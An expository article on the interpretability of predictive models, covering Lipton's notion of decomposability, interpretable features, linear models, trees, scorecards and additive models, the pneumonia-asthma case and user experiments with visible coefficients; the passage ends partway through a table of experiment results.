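# Models that can be understood part by part, and the fragility of feature-level explanations

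## What would it take for every part of a model to make sense?

A predictive model is a rule that turns measurements into an estimate. A bank can use one to turn an applicant's income, debts and payment history into a probability of repayment, and a hospital can use one to turn a patient's heart rate and blood pressure into a risk of death. Most such models come from supervised learning, in which a computer program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates are close to the known outcomes of many past cases. These numbers are the model's parameters, and the measurements are its features. Calculating an estimate from the features may take one short sum or billions of multiplications.

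The degree to which people can understand such a model is usually called interpretability, but researchers have used the word for several different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) observed that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he proposed narrower terms. He used transparency to mean understanding how a model works. He distinguished it from post-hoc explanation, which draws useful information out of a finished model, often without revealing how it works. An example is a picture that highlights the regions of a photograph that most influenced its classification.

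Lipton looked for transparency in the whole model, in its parts and in the algorithm that trains it. A whole model has simulatability if a person can use the input data and the parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is a matter of judgement, but Lipton thought the limits of human cognition leave little room for disagreement. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. For a linear model, mathematicians know the shape of the error that training minimises, and they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution even on data nobody has collected yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which have many layers of calculation. Their training worked well in practice, but researchers did not understand why.

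A model is decomposable, or transparent in its parts, when every input, parameter and calculation can be explained intuitively on its own. In Lipton's examples, a node in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and one might describe the weights of a linear model as strengths of association between each feature and the outcome.

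Lipton traced the idea to "intelligibility" as used in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). Lou, Caruana and Gehrke wanted users to understand what each feature contributes to a prediction. Their condition allows a relation of any shape between a single feature and the outcome, but rules out complex interactions between features. They ranked linear models as the most intelligible and least accurate, unrestricted models such as large collections of trees as the least intelligible and most accurate, and additive models, which give each feature its own curve, in between. Lipton's definition also requires the inputs themselves to be understandable, so a linear model built on unnamed columns fails it even though each column's contribution is known.

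Lipton also warned, alongside his definition, that the weights of a linear model may seem intuitive but can be fragile, changing with the choice of features and the preparation of the data. For example, vaccination might appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on which other features the model includes. In the 2016 text, Lipton describes "associations" that change sign, while in the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* he refers to the coefficient. The second wording is more exact because the plain association between vaccination and flu in a dataset stays the same whatever else goes into the model.

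### Three models and their numbers

Linear regression estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the features:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here ŷ is the estimate, the x's are the features, the w's are the coefficients (or weights), and b is the intercept, which is the estimate when every feature is zero. Training usually picks the b and w's that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose that such a model estimates systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury, as 90 + 0.5 × age in years + 0.3 × weight in kilograms. For a person of 40 who weighs 70 kg, it gives 90 + 20 + 21 = 131. The coefficient of 0.5 means that if two people weigh the same and one is a year older, the estimate for the older person is half a millimetre higher. A coefficient describes the association between a feature and the outcome when only the other included features are held fixed. Salt intake and medication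 are not in this model, so they may differ between the two people, and any part of their influence that varies with age is included in the 0.5. The coefficient of 0.3 also does not predict what would happen to someone who lost ten kilograms, because training finds associations and, as Lipton pointed out, an unobserved cause may lie behind both the feature and the outcome.

For outcomes that either happen or do not, the usual relative of this model is logistic regression. It works with odds, the probability p that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The weighted sum gives the logarithm of the odds:

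log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

If F is the sum on the right, the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F)) converts it back to a probability, which is between 0 and 1 for any value of F.

A decision tree has no weighted sum. It is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path ends in a leaf that holds an estimate. The philosopher Tim Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, describes the standard way to grow one for a numerical outcome. The program tries every feature and every cut-off that occurs in the data, divides the cases in two, gives each group the average outcome of its members, and keeps the division with the smallest error. It repeats this inside each group until the tree reaches a set size, and then prunes branches that add more complexity than accuracy. The finished tree is the function

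f(x) = c₁·I(x in R₁) + c₂·I(x in R₂) + … + cₘ·I(x in Rₘ)

where R₁ to Rₘ are the regions into which the questions divide the cases, the c's are the averages in those regions, and I equals 1 for a case inside the region and 0 for a case outside it. Every case falls into exactly one region, so all but one of the terms vanish.

### Inputs

An input makes sense only if it is a named quantity and the model's users understand how it was measured. Lipton concluded that models with anonymous or highly engineered features (those a developer has computed from the original measurements) can fail the definition because of their inputs alone, regardless of their weights.

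*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that confusing features were the main obstacle in practice. It draws on work introducing or explaining models in five fields, including child welfare, where social workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a lasso regression, a linear model whose training pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. People had designed its more than 400 features by hand and described them in ordinary words. When the social workers saw how much each feature had contributed, most of their confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, not from the type of model or explanation, even though textbooks count linear regression among the easiest models to read. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another lowered the risk when both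 parents' dates of birth were missing, and one expert could not imagine why that would protect a child. These are observations from user studies, not a measured comparison of well and badly described features.

Zytek and colleagues then listed properties that a feature may need, using an imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed as an example. They call a feature readable if users can tell what it refers to, understandable if it is a real-world quantity that users can reason about, and meaningful if users have reason to expect it to relate to the outcome. A feature is model-ready if it is already in the form required for training.

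| Feature | Readable | Understandable | Meaningful | Model-ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horsepower | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalized horsepower | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Colour is blue" (true or false) | yes | no | no | yes |
| x12, an arbitrary engineered feature | no | no | no | yes |
| Quality, a composite score | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The composite score is the only feature in the table that is both understandable and ready for the model, but users cannot trace it back to the measurements behind it or recompute it from them. Developers rescale horsepower and split colour into true-or-false columns because training goes better that way, or will not run otherwise, so anyone reading the model sees the converted features. Even a plain name may not make clear how a feature was computed, since "yearly miles travelled" could be a total, an average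 or a trend.

Decomposability requires features to be readable and understandable, and it requires users to know how each value was produced, including whether it was measured at all. The satellite operators who worked with Zytek and colleagues asked for values filled in by software to be marked, because they had been mistaking them for real ones. Whether a feature is meaningful is a separate question about its relation to the outcome. For example, a user can understand what a missing date of birth is and still be baffled by its coefficient.

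Engineering a feature does not always make it harder to understand. Child-welfare screeners relied on age bands that followed child development (infant, toddler, teenager), and teachers of online courses found "participation" more useful than the separate counts behind it. But cutting elevation into bands of equal width, such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres, produces a feature that doesn't match anything an ecologist would recognise. The two kinds of engineering are hard to distinguish in general, and few researchers have tried. Of the 106 papers on interpretable features that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, only 30 offered any definition of the term, and only one measured interpretability with a user study.

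### Parameters

A parameter makes sense if it has a unit and someone can say what it means in a sentence. The unit of a linear coefficient is the unit of the output per unit of the feature, such as millimetres of mercury per year of age in the blood-pressure model. For a yes-or-no feature, the coefficient is the difference in the estimate between two otherwise similar cases. Trees are even easier to understand, because a cut-off has the unit of its feature and a leaf has the unit of the outcome. Räz notes that in a deep neural network the relation between a single parameter and the output is not straightforward, and there is no obvious sentence that says what such a parameter means.

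Some parameters look obscure but have a good interpretation. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) deals with hospital records full of gaps. A common method is to enter zero for a missing value x and add a companion feature m, which is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. A linear model then contains the terms w·x + θ·m. For a patient without the measurement, these terms equal θ, which is exactly what a measured value of θ/w would have contributed. If w is 0.02 per unit of blood glucose and θ is 1.8, every patient without a glucose test gets the estimate that a reading of 90 would have given. This interpretation explains the parameter but also shows that it is crude, because the substitute value is 90 regardless of the patient's earlier readings or anything else in the record.

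Lipton's warning applies specifically to the parameters, and Räz has a reply to it. He distinguishes understanding a model, which means grasping how its output depends on its inputs, from understanding with a model, which means using it to learn about the world. He grants that linear models' dependence on the choice of variables is a real problem, but he counts it as a problem of understanding with the model. On this view, a given linear model is clear in itself, no matter how different its coefficients would have been with another feature set.

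The distinction between describing a model and describing people is sound, but putting a parameter into words usually turns it into a claim about people. The warning doesn't apply to "The model multiplies age by 0.5", but that statement is of little use to a doctor. "Older people of the same weight have higher blood pressure" is a claim about people, and so is Lipton's own description of weights as strengths of association. Anyone who wants parameters to be intuitive in that richer sense has to ask whether they would change if the model used different features.

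### Calculations

A calculation makes sense if a person can foresee its effect. Räz takes a similar standard from a proposal in the philosophy of science that people understand a representation to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating them.

Multiplying features by constants and adding the results easily meets this standard. In a linear model, the same change in a feature produces the same change in the output everywhere, so a single trial at one point shows the effect at all the others. Räz notes that no other kind of model has this property. Comparing a value with a cut-off is also easy to follow, although it makes the output jump. With a cut-off at 150, a rise in blood pressure from 120 to 149 changes nothing, but a rise from 149 to 151 may send the patient to a quite different leaf. Products of features are harder to follow. If a model multiplies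 age by weight, the effect of an extra year depends on the person's weight.

Logistic regression treats the weighted sum as the logarithm of the odds and converts it to a probability, a step that is easy to forget. If a yes-or-no feature has a coefficient of 0.7, its presence adds 0.7 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2.01. A patient whose probability was 5% had odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Doubling them gives 0.106, which is a probability of 0.106/1.106, or about 9.6%. The same coefficient raises a probability of 50% to about 67%, and one of 95% to about 97.5%. The feature can therefore add 4.6, 17 or 2.5 percentage points, depending on the patient's other features.

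This step is intuitive in some ways. Someone who has learned it can predict that a positive coefficient always raises the probability, that the ratio of the odds is always the same, and that the probability changes most near the middle of the scale. But "doubles the odds" is easy to misread as "doubles the risk". That is nearly right for the patient at 5%, but for the patient at 50% it would mean a risk of 100%.

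### Clear parts and an unclear whole

A model can pass every one of these tests and still be too large for anyone to understand as a whole. A decision tree twelve levels deep, in which every branch runs to the bottom, has 4,095 questions and 4,096 leaves. Every question may be as plain as "Is diastolic blood pressure over 150?", and every leaf may give a readable risk for one group of patients. A doctor can follow one patient through twelve questions in about a minute, but could not keep all 4,096 groups in mind or say in general how the model handles, for example, elderly patients with low blood pressure.

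Lipton noted that a tree can be large even when the paths through it are short, and suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation behind a single prediction. Räz adds that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly and so imitate functions of any complexity, and concludes that only small trees are interpretable. Understanding one region of a tree also doesn't help a person understand the next. Linear models have less of this problem, but Räz accepts that people may stop understanding one as the number of inputs grows, and the child-welfare screeners complained of this kind of overload. Neither Lipton nor Räz says how large a model must be for this to happen, and Räz holds that understanding declines gradually.

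A model can also be small enough to work through by hand without every part making sense. A neural network with two inputs and three internal units needs about a dozen multiplications and additions, which a person can do on paper, but the values its internal units pass on may have no name or unit of measurement. Lipton therefore did not consider linear models, rule lists or trees inherently interpretable, and noted that a large model of any of these types could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

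### Engineered inputs and accuracy

Researchers at the time believed that more accurate models tended to be less intelligible. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues wrote in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Lipton argued that this view understated the drawbacks of linear models. He claimed that they often need heavily engineered features to compete, and so lose decomposability, while deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed features whose meaning is plain. As evidence, he cited his study with Kale and Wetzel.

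They used records of 10,401 stays in the paediatric intensive care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles, with 13 variables such as heart rate, blood glucose and urine output, to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had. They compared logistic regression with a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the record hour by hour. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For a single diagnosis, this is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, and 1 is perfect. The figures below pool all the diagnoses, so predicting only from how common each diagnosis is already gives an AUC well above the 0.5 of pure guessing.

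| Model | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each diagnosis | none | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression | hourly values, gaps filled and flagged | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 624 engineered features of the measurements | 0.840 |
| Logistic regression | the same plus 416 features of the gaps | 0.847 |
| Multilayer perceptron | all 1,040 engineered features | 0.867 |
| LSTM | hourly values, gaps set to zero and flagged | 0.873 |

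Feature engineering closed only about half of the gap between the linear model and the LSTM. The multilayer perceptron came close to the LSTM with the same features. So Lipton is right that linear models can get closer to recurrent networks by giving up decomposability, but he somewhat overstates how close they get.

The 1,040 features make the model less decomposable, mainly because they make its coefficients hard to interpret. Most of the features are easy to describe individually. For each variable, over the whole stay and over three shorter windows, the researchers computed the first and last values and their difference, the maximum, minimum, mean, median, quartiles and standard deviation, and the slope and intercept of a fitted line. Only a few features are awkward, such as the standard deviation of the missing-value flag, which peaks when a variable is missing exactly half of the time.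 But two patients with the same first value and the same difference must have the same last value, so the coefficient of the last value cannot be interpreted with the other features held fixed. The mean can rise while the median, maximum, minimum and slope stay the same, but a nurse would not recognise that as a change in the patient. Lipton and colleagues asked whether such features undermine the chief advantage of the linear model. They do for these coefficients, although the researchers built the set to improve prediction, and a developer who cared more about interpreting the weights could have kept far fewer features.

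Later work on intensive care supports the part of the claim about linear models. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) still computes summaries much like those of 2016, because linear models and trees cannot take in a time series directly. The summaries include both the last value of a variable and its square, so again one cannot be varied while the other is held fixed. On the benchmark *MIMIC-Sepsis* (2025), deep models beat the linear baseline on every task. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.717, compared with 0.749 for XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and 0.760 for a recurrent network on the same kind of records.

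The contrast with deep networks that need no feature engineering has held up less well. According to *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025), off-the-shelf deep networks often struggle to match tree-based models on tabular data. *TWICE* (2026) scored 144 combinations of conventional models and inputs on 19 intensive-care tasks. The strongest was LightGBM, another program that adds up small trees, with engineered summaries as inputs. Its mean AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.791 for logistic regression on summaries. The more accurate but less transparent model also relied on engineered inputs here, so needing them is not a drawback of the linear model alone.

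*MedFeat* (2026), which uses language models to propose new features for both logistic regression and XGBoost, notes that logistic regression, a linear model, sometimes outperforms more complex models in clinical research. When it does so using only a few familiar measurements, researchers can keep inputs they understand without losing accuracy.

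## How close do trees, scorecards and additive models come?

A small decision tree built on familiar measurements is decomposable in the sense that each question can be understood on its own, but questions about the same feature can appear in several branches. Suppose the first question in a tree is whether the patient is over 65. The next question is whether diastolic blood pressure is below 60 for older patients, and whether it is above 100 for younger ones. The effect of blood pressure then depends on the answer about age. A doctor who suspects that the tree handles low blood pressure badly has to search every branch for questions about it, and correcting one branch doesn't change the others.

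A credit scorecard is a table that scores each feature separately. The developer divides each feature into bands and gives each band a whole number of points. The lender looks up the applicant's bands, adds the points and compares the total with a cut-off. An applicant might get 30 points for an account more than five years old, 5 for two missed payments and 40 for debts below a fifth of income, for a total of 75. Developers often derive the points from a logistic regression by multiplying its coefficients by a constant and rounding. If they want 20 points to double the odds of repayment, the constant is 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, and a coefficient of 0.7 becomes 20 points. Rounding changes a band's points by at most half a point, which changes the odds by less than 2%.

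Scorecards also make it easier to give reasons. US credit rules, quoted in Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), require a lender who refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. With a scorecard, the lender can list the features on which the applicant fell furthest short of the maximum. But the score jumps at the edge of each band, as a tree's output does at a cut-off.

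### Additive models

An additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a shape function that turns one feature's value into its contribution to the total. The link function g relates the total to the expected outcome. For a quantity such as blood pressure, g usually changes nothing. For a yes-or-no outcome, g is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression. The result is a linear model if every shape function is a straight line, and a scorecard if every one is a step function with rounded values.

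A user can plot each shape function and read off the contribution of any value. Lou and colleagues demonstrated this on 10,000 cases generated from y = x₁ + x₂² + √x₃ + log x₄ + exp(x₅) + 2 sin x₆ plus noise. An additive model can fit such data perfectly apart from the noise, and its six plots show a line, a parabola, a sine wave and so on. The researchers also fitted an additive model to 1,030 measurements of concrete strength. Strength rose almost linearly with the amount of cement, but its relation to water and to age was much more complicated, so the single slopes of a linear model would have been misleading.

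The older way to fit the shape functions is backfitting. The program starts with every function at zero and fits the first one to the outcome. It fits the second to the residuals, which are what remains of the outcome after subtracting the first, and so on through all the features. Then it goes back through the features, replacing each function with a new one fitted to the residuals left by all the others, and repeats this cycle until the functions stop changing.

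A small example shows why the program has to cycle through the features more than once. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where the two features have mean zero, equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and let both shape functions be straight lines. On the first pass, x₁ gets a slope of 1.5 because it picks up half of the effect of x₂, which leaves only 0.75 for x₂. On the second pass the slopes are 1.125 and 0.9375, and they approach the correct values of 1 and 1 with further passes.

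Boosting also works on residuals and goes through the features in turn, but it adds to each shape function instead of replacing it. In the version that Lou and colleagues recommended, each addition is a small decision tree, with about two to four leaves, that splits on only one feature. At each step, they averaged 100 such trees fitted to random resamples of the data (bagging) to make the result less sensitive to individual cases. A feature may end up with hundreds of trees, but their sum still depends on that feature alone and forms one curve. They decided when to stop by tracking the error on cases held back from training.

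Lou and colleagues compared these methods on eleven datasets, setting the error of additive models with smooth curves (splines) to 1.00. Linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, the best boosted additive model 0.95, and random forests, which combine many unrestricted trees, 0.84. The boosted additive model therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the linear models and the forests. It closed about nine-tenths of the gap when estimating quantities and two-thirds in yes-or-no classification.

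Lou and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) proposed adding a small number of terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each for a pair of features. A user can read each term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The program fits the best model without pairs, then ranks all pairs by how much of the residuals they account for. It keeps only the top few, since even 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

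Two more recent types of additive model differ in how they produce the curves. In an explainable boosting machine, each shape function is a collection of boosted trees. In a neural additive model, each feature has its own small neural network, and the program trains all the networks together. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, credit the neural version, introduced in 2021, with reviving interest in additive models among deep-learning researchers. Its inventors designed special units to capture sudden jumps in the data, but later work found that standard units did better in practice.

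Neither type strictly satisfies Lipton's definition, since a user can interpret only the finished curve, not the network weights or the hundreds of trees behind it. This matters little for boosted trees, because the developer can discard the trees and keep a table of the curve's steps, in which every entry has a plain meaning.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for models of this kind comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana and colleagues describe. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one of its datasets, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

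The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide on admission might have sent asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept earlier ones alive. The researchers were certain that the neural network contained the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but had no way to find out what other dangerous patterns the network contained. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It also had a negative coefficient for asthma, but anyone could see and change it.

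Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with additive models. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and had 46 features, from age and blood pressure to laboratory tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also trained models to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days of going home, using 3,956 features, with 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

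| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences on the pneumonia data are small. If deaths were as common among the test patients as in the whole dataset, the test set included only about 470 deaths, so a gap of a few thousandths could be chance. On these figures, the readable models gave up no noticeable accuracy on either task. Most of their advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the curves. The logistic model used bands drawn up by medical experts, including ten for age. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

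The pneumonia model has 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of features, and the term for asthma again lowers the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues present these repairs as options and do not describe a repaired model in use. Deleting a term is simple because they shifted every curve to average zero over the training patients, so the average score stays the same. Redrawing one requires outside knowledge because the data include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to estimate how many would die without it.

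Deleting the asthma term after training also differs from retraining the model without asthma. After retraining, the curves of related features, such as chronic lung disease, could capture part of the pattern, and the expert would no longer find it labeled as asthma.

The plots revealed other problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds heart disease to the list. It reports the researchers' belief that the old neural network had learned the same patterns, which went unnoticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them. The plot for heart rate was oddly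 flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had coded them all as zero, along with the missing values.

Whether the asthma term is an error depends on what the model is used for. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, but said it needed repair before it could guide treatment. The term describes the patients correctly in both cases. Experts recognised the conflict with the intended use because the term was visible and they already knew that asthma is dangerous. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would have been much harder to notice.

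The curves can also be detailed. For age, the contribution to the log odds of death is flat at −0.27 up to 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds by about 1.9. The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and that the second might come from doctors treating the very old differently or be an artefact of the model. They could not tell which details were real, and warned that some curves would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

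One patient in the readmission study shows how this can happen even when every term is visible. The model gave this patient a 93% probability of returning. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital admissions ever (40), in the last twelve months (19), in the last six (10) and in the last three (4). They add 0.314, 0.302, 0.278 and 0.214 to the log odds, which together triple the odds. But an admission in the last three months counts in all four features. The total contribution of recent and frequent admissions is informative, but the model could have divided it quite differently among the four features.

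### Curves that can change without changing the predictions

The simplest way for the parts to change is by a constant. As Zhang and colleagues point out, anyone can add a number Δ to one shape function and subtract it from another:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δ] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ]

Adding a constant to one feature's curve and subtracting it from another's leaves an additive model's predictions the same, but a feature that seemed to lower everyone's risk may now seem to raise it. Caruana and colleagues prevented this by making each curve average zero. This makes the constants identifiable, which means the data and the fitting rule allow only one choice.

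Pairwise terms need a stronger rule, because a heat map can hide effects that belong to single features. If two features both have an average of 5, then

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 5)(x₂ − 5) + 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 25

A model that contains only the term on the left has no separate curve for either feature, so a reader of the single-feature plots will conclude that neither matters on its own. A model in the form on the right gives each feature a slope of 5. Orthogonality constraints select the form on the right by requiring every term to average zero over each of its features in turn, so the heat map can contain only what the single-feature curves cannot express.

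These constraints do not help when features depend on each other. Statisticians call it concurvity when a curve of one feature is close to a sum of curves of the others. It extends collinearity, which covers only straight-line relations. For example, a model might have separate terms for a tumour's diameter d and its cross-section a. If the tumours are round, a = 0.785d², so a model that adds 0.2a to the risk score and nothing for diameter makes the same predictions as one that adds 0.3925d² and subtracts 0.3a. A larger area raises the risk score in the first model but lowers it in the second, where the diameter term compensates. Centring the curves does not rule out either version.

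The version the user sees then depends on the fitting program. If x₁ and x₂ in the backfitting example above are identical, not just correlated, x₁ gets a slope of 2 on the first pass and x₂ gets a slope of 0. Starting with x₂ reverses the result. Boosting in small alternating steps would give each feature a slope close to 1. All three models make the same predictions whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, so held-out data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

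Zhang and colleagues showed by simulation that something similar can happen when the relations are only approximate. They drew X₁, X₂ and X₃ evenly between 0 and 1 and computed four more features from them with a little noise. One was X₅, which is X₃² plus noise, and another was X₆, which depends on X₂ and X₃. The outcome was

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The noise in Y had a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model could have a typical error much below that. The researchers then trained neural additive models on different sets of features, five times per set, from different random starting points.

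| Features in the model | Error on test data | Spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

The second row uses exactly the features in the equation for Y. The third uses X₃ instead of X₅, which works because X₅³ is approximately X₃⁶. The two errors differ by about as much as errors from separate runs of the same model, but the plots show part of the outcome as a contribution from X₅ in the second row and from X₃ in the third.

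The third model also identifies a real influence on Y, because X₅ is computed from X₃ and changing X₃ would change Y. The model with X₅ shows the direct influence, while the model with X₃ shows the influence one step further back. A user who sees only one of these models will not learn that the other exists. With real data, nobody has the equation to check the models against. A model can even assign a curve to a feature that has no relation to the outcome, if that feature helps to cancel noise in another.

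One proposed repair is to choose features that overlap as little as possible before training. Another, which Siems and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a penalty to the training objective. The program minimises

error + λ × R

where R is based on the average absolute correlation between the outputs of each pair of shape functions. A larger λ makes the program accept more error in return for less correlated curves. With two identical features, the penalised model uses only one of them. This removes the redundancy, but the choice of feature is still arbitrary, and a user who wants to learn about the data may prefer to know that there were two.

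Zhang and colleagues also constructed a case in which the penalty lowers the correlation without making the curves easier to understand. They used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 and the function

f(x) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

As they increased λ, the shape functions of their neural additive models became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly, so each feature's separate contribution remained hard to identify. Correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x². Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

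Part of the difficulty in this example would remain without the penalty. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the function equals 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|. An additive model without pairwise terms cannot represent the distance, and the straight-line part of its best fit rises with both features, although the single-feature terms in the original formula both fall. The example shows that low correlation is a poor measure of interpretability, but the model would need a pairwise term in any case. For strongly overlapping features, Zhang and colleagues favour giving experts several good models instead of one.

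### The cost of exact answers

Some questions about an additive model take a lot of computing to answer, even when its curves are fixed and visible. When used for classification, the model adds up its terms and compares the sum with a cut-off. A user might ask which features were sufficient for a decision, meaning that the decision would stay the same whatever values the other features had.

Suppose the cut-off is 0 and a patient gets +0.8 for age, +0.5 for blood pressure and −0.2 for temperature. The lowest possible contributions of these features are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5. Age alone is not sufficient, because the sum could fall to 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. Age and blood pressure together are sufficient, because the sum cannot fall below 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8. To find the smallest sufficient set, a program only has to rank the features by how far their contributions could fall and fix them in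 that order, largest drop first, until the sum cannot fall below the cut-off. But it needs the lowest point of every curve, which can be hard to find if the curve comes from a neural network.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how the number of steps needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the model. In the table, "fast" means that a known method takes a number of steps that grows only as a power of the size. "Hard" means that no such method exists for all models, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features can become known one at a time.

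| Question | Features with a short list of values | Continuous features, spline curves | Continuous features, curves from networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is the smallest sufficient set? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change could alter the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| What are the Shapley values for a numerical output? | fast | fast | hard |
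| What are the Shapley values for a yes-or-no decision? | hard, but fast with coarsely rounded weights | hard | hard |
| Can this feature ever affect the decision? | hard | fast | hard |

The difference between the two kinds of Shapley value comes from the cut-off. For a numerical output and independent features, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve above the curve's average, so a user can read it from the plot. With a cut-off, the effect of one feature depends on how close the sum of the others is to the cut-off, so the program has to consider combinations of the other features.

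These results concern the worst case, and a person looking at a plot can often see the lowest point of a curve even when it would be hard to compute with certainty. Still, the results are a reason to prefer simple parts. Bassan and colleagues recommend restricting each feature to a limited number of values and rounding the weights, as scorecard developers have long done.

### Experiments on people

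Experiments can test whether seeing a model's parts helps people. The largest set covered here is in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Some had a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the rest saw only its estimate. The two models gave the same estimates for almost all the apartments, so differences between the groups had to come from the presentation.

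To keep the models comparable, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues trained the two-feature model first, then kept its coefficients of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot in the eight-feature model and fitted only the other six. The total number of rooms got a negative coefficient to compensate for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. They noted that this might have confused participants or looked like a mistake.

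In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they predicted the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate and then gave their own. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients predicted its estimates best, and those who saw all eight coefficients did worst. But the people shown the two-feature model with its coefficients followed its estimates no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without coefficients. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's estimate unchanged.

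The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model overpriced one of them, an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that coefficient corrected the estimate less than people who could not. The researchers ran later experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | Change to the design | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
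|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | none | less correction |
| 2 | 750 | prices reduced to a tenth | less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimates first, before seeing any model | no significant difference |
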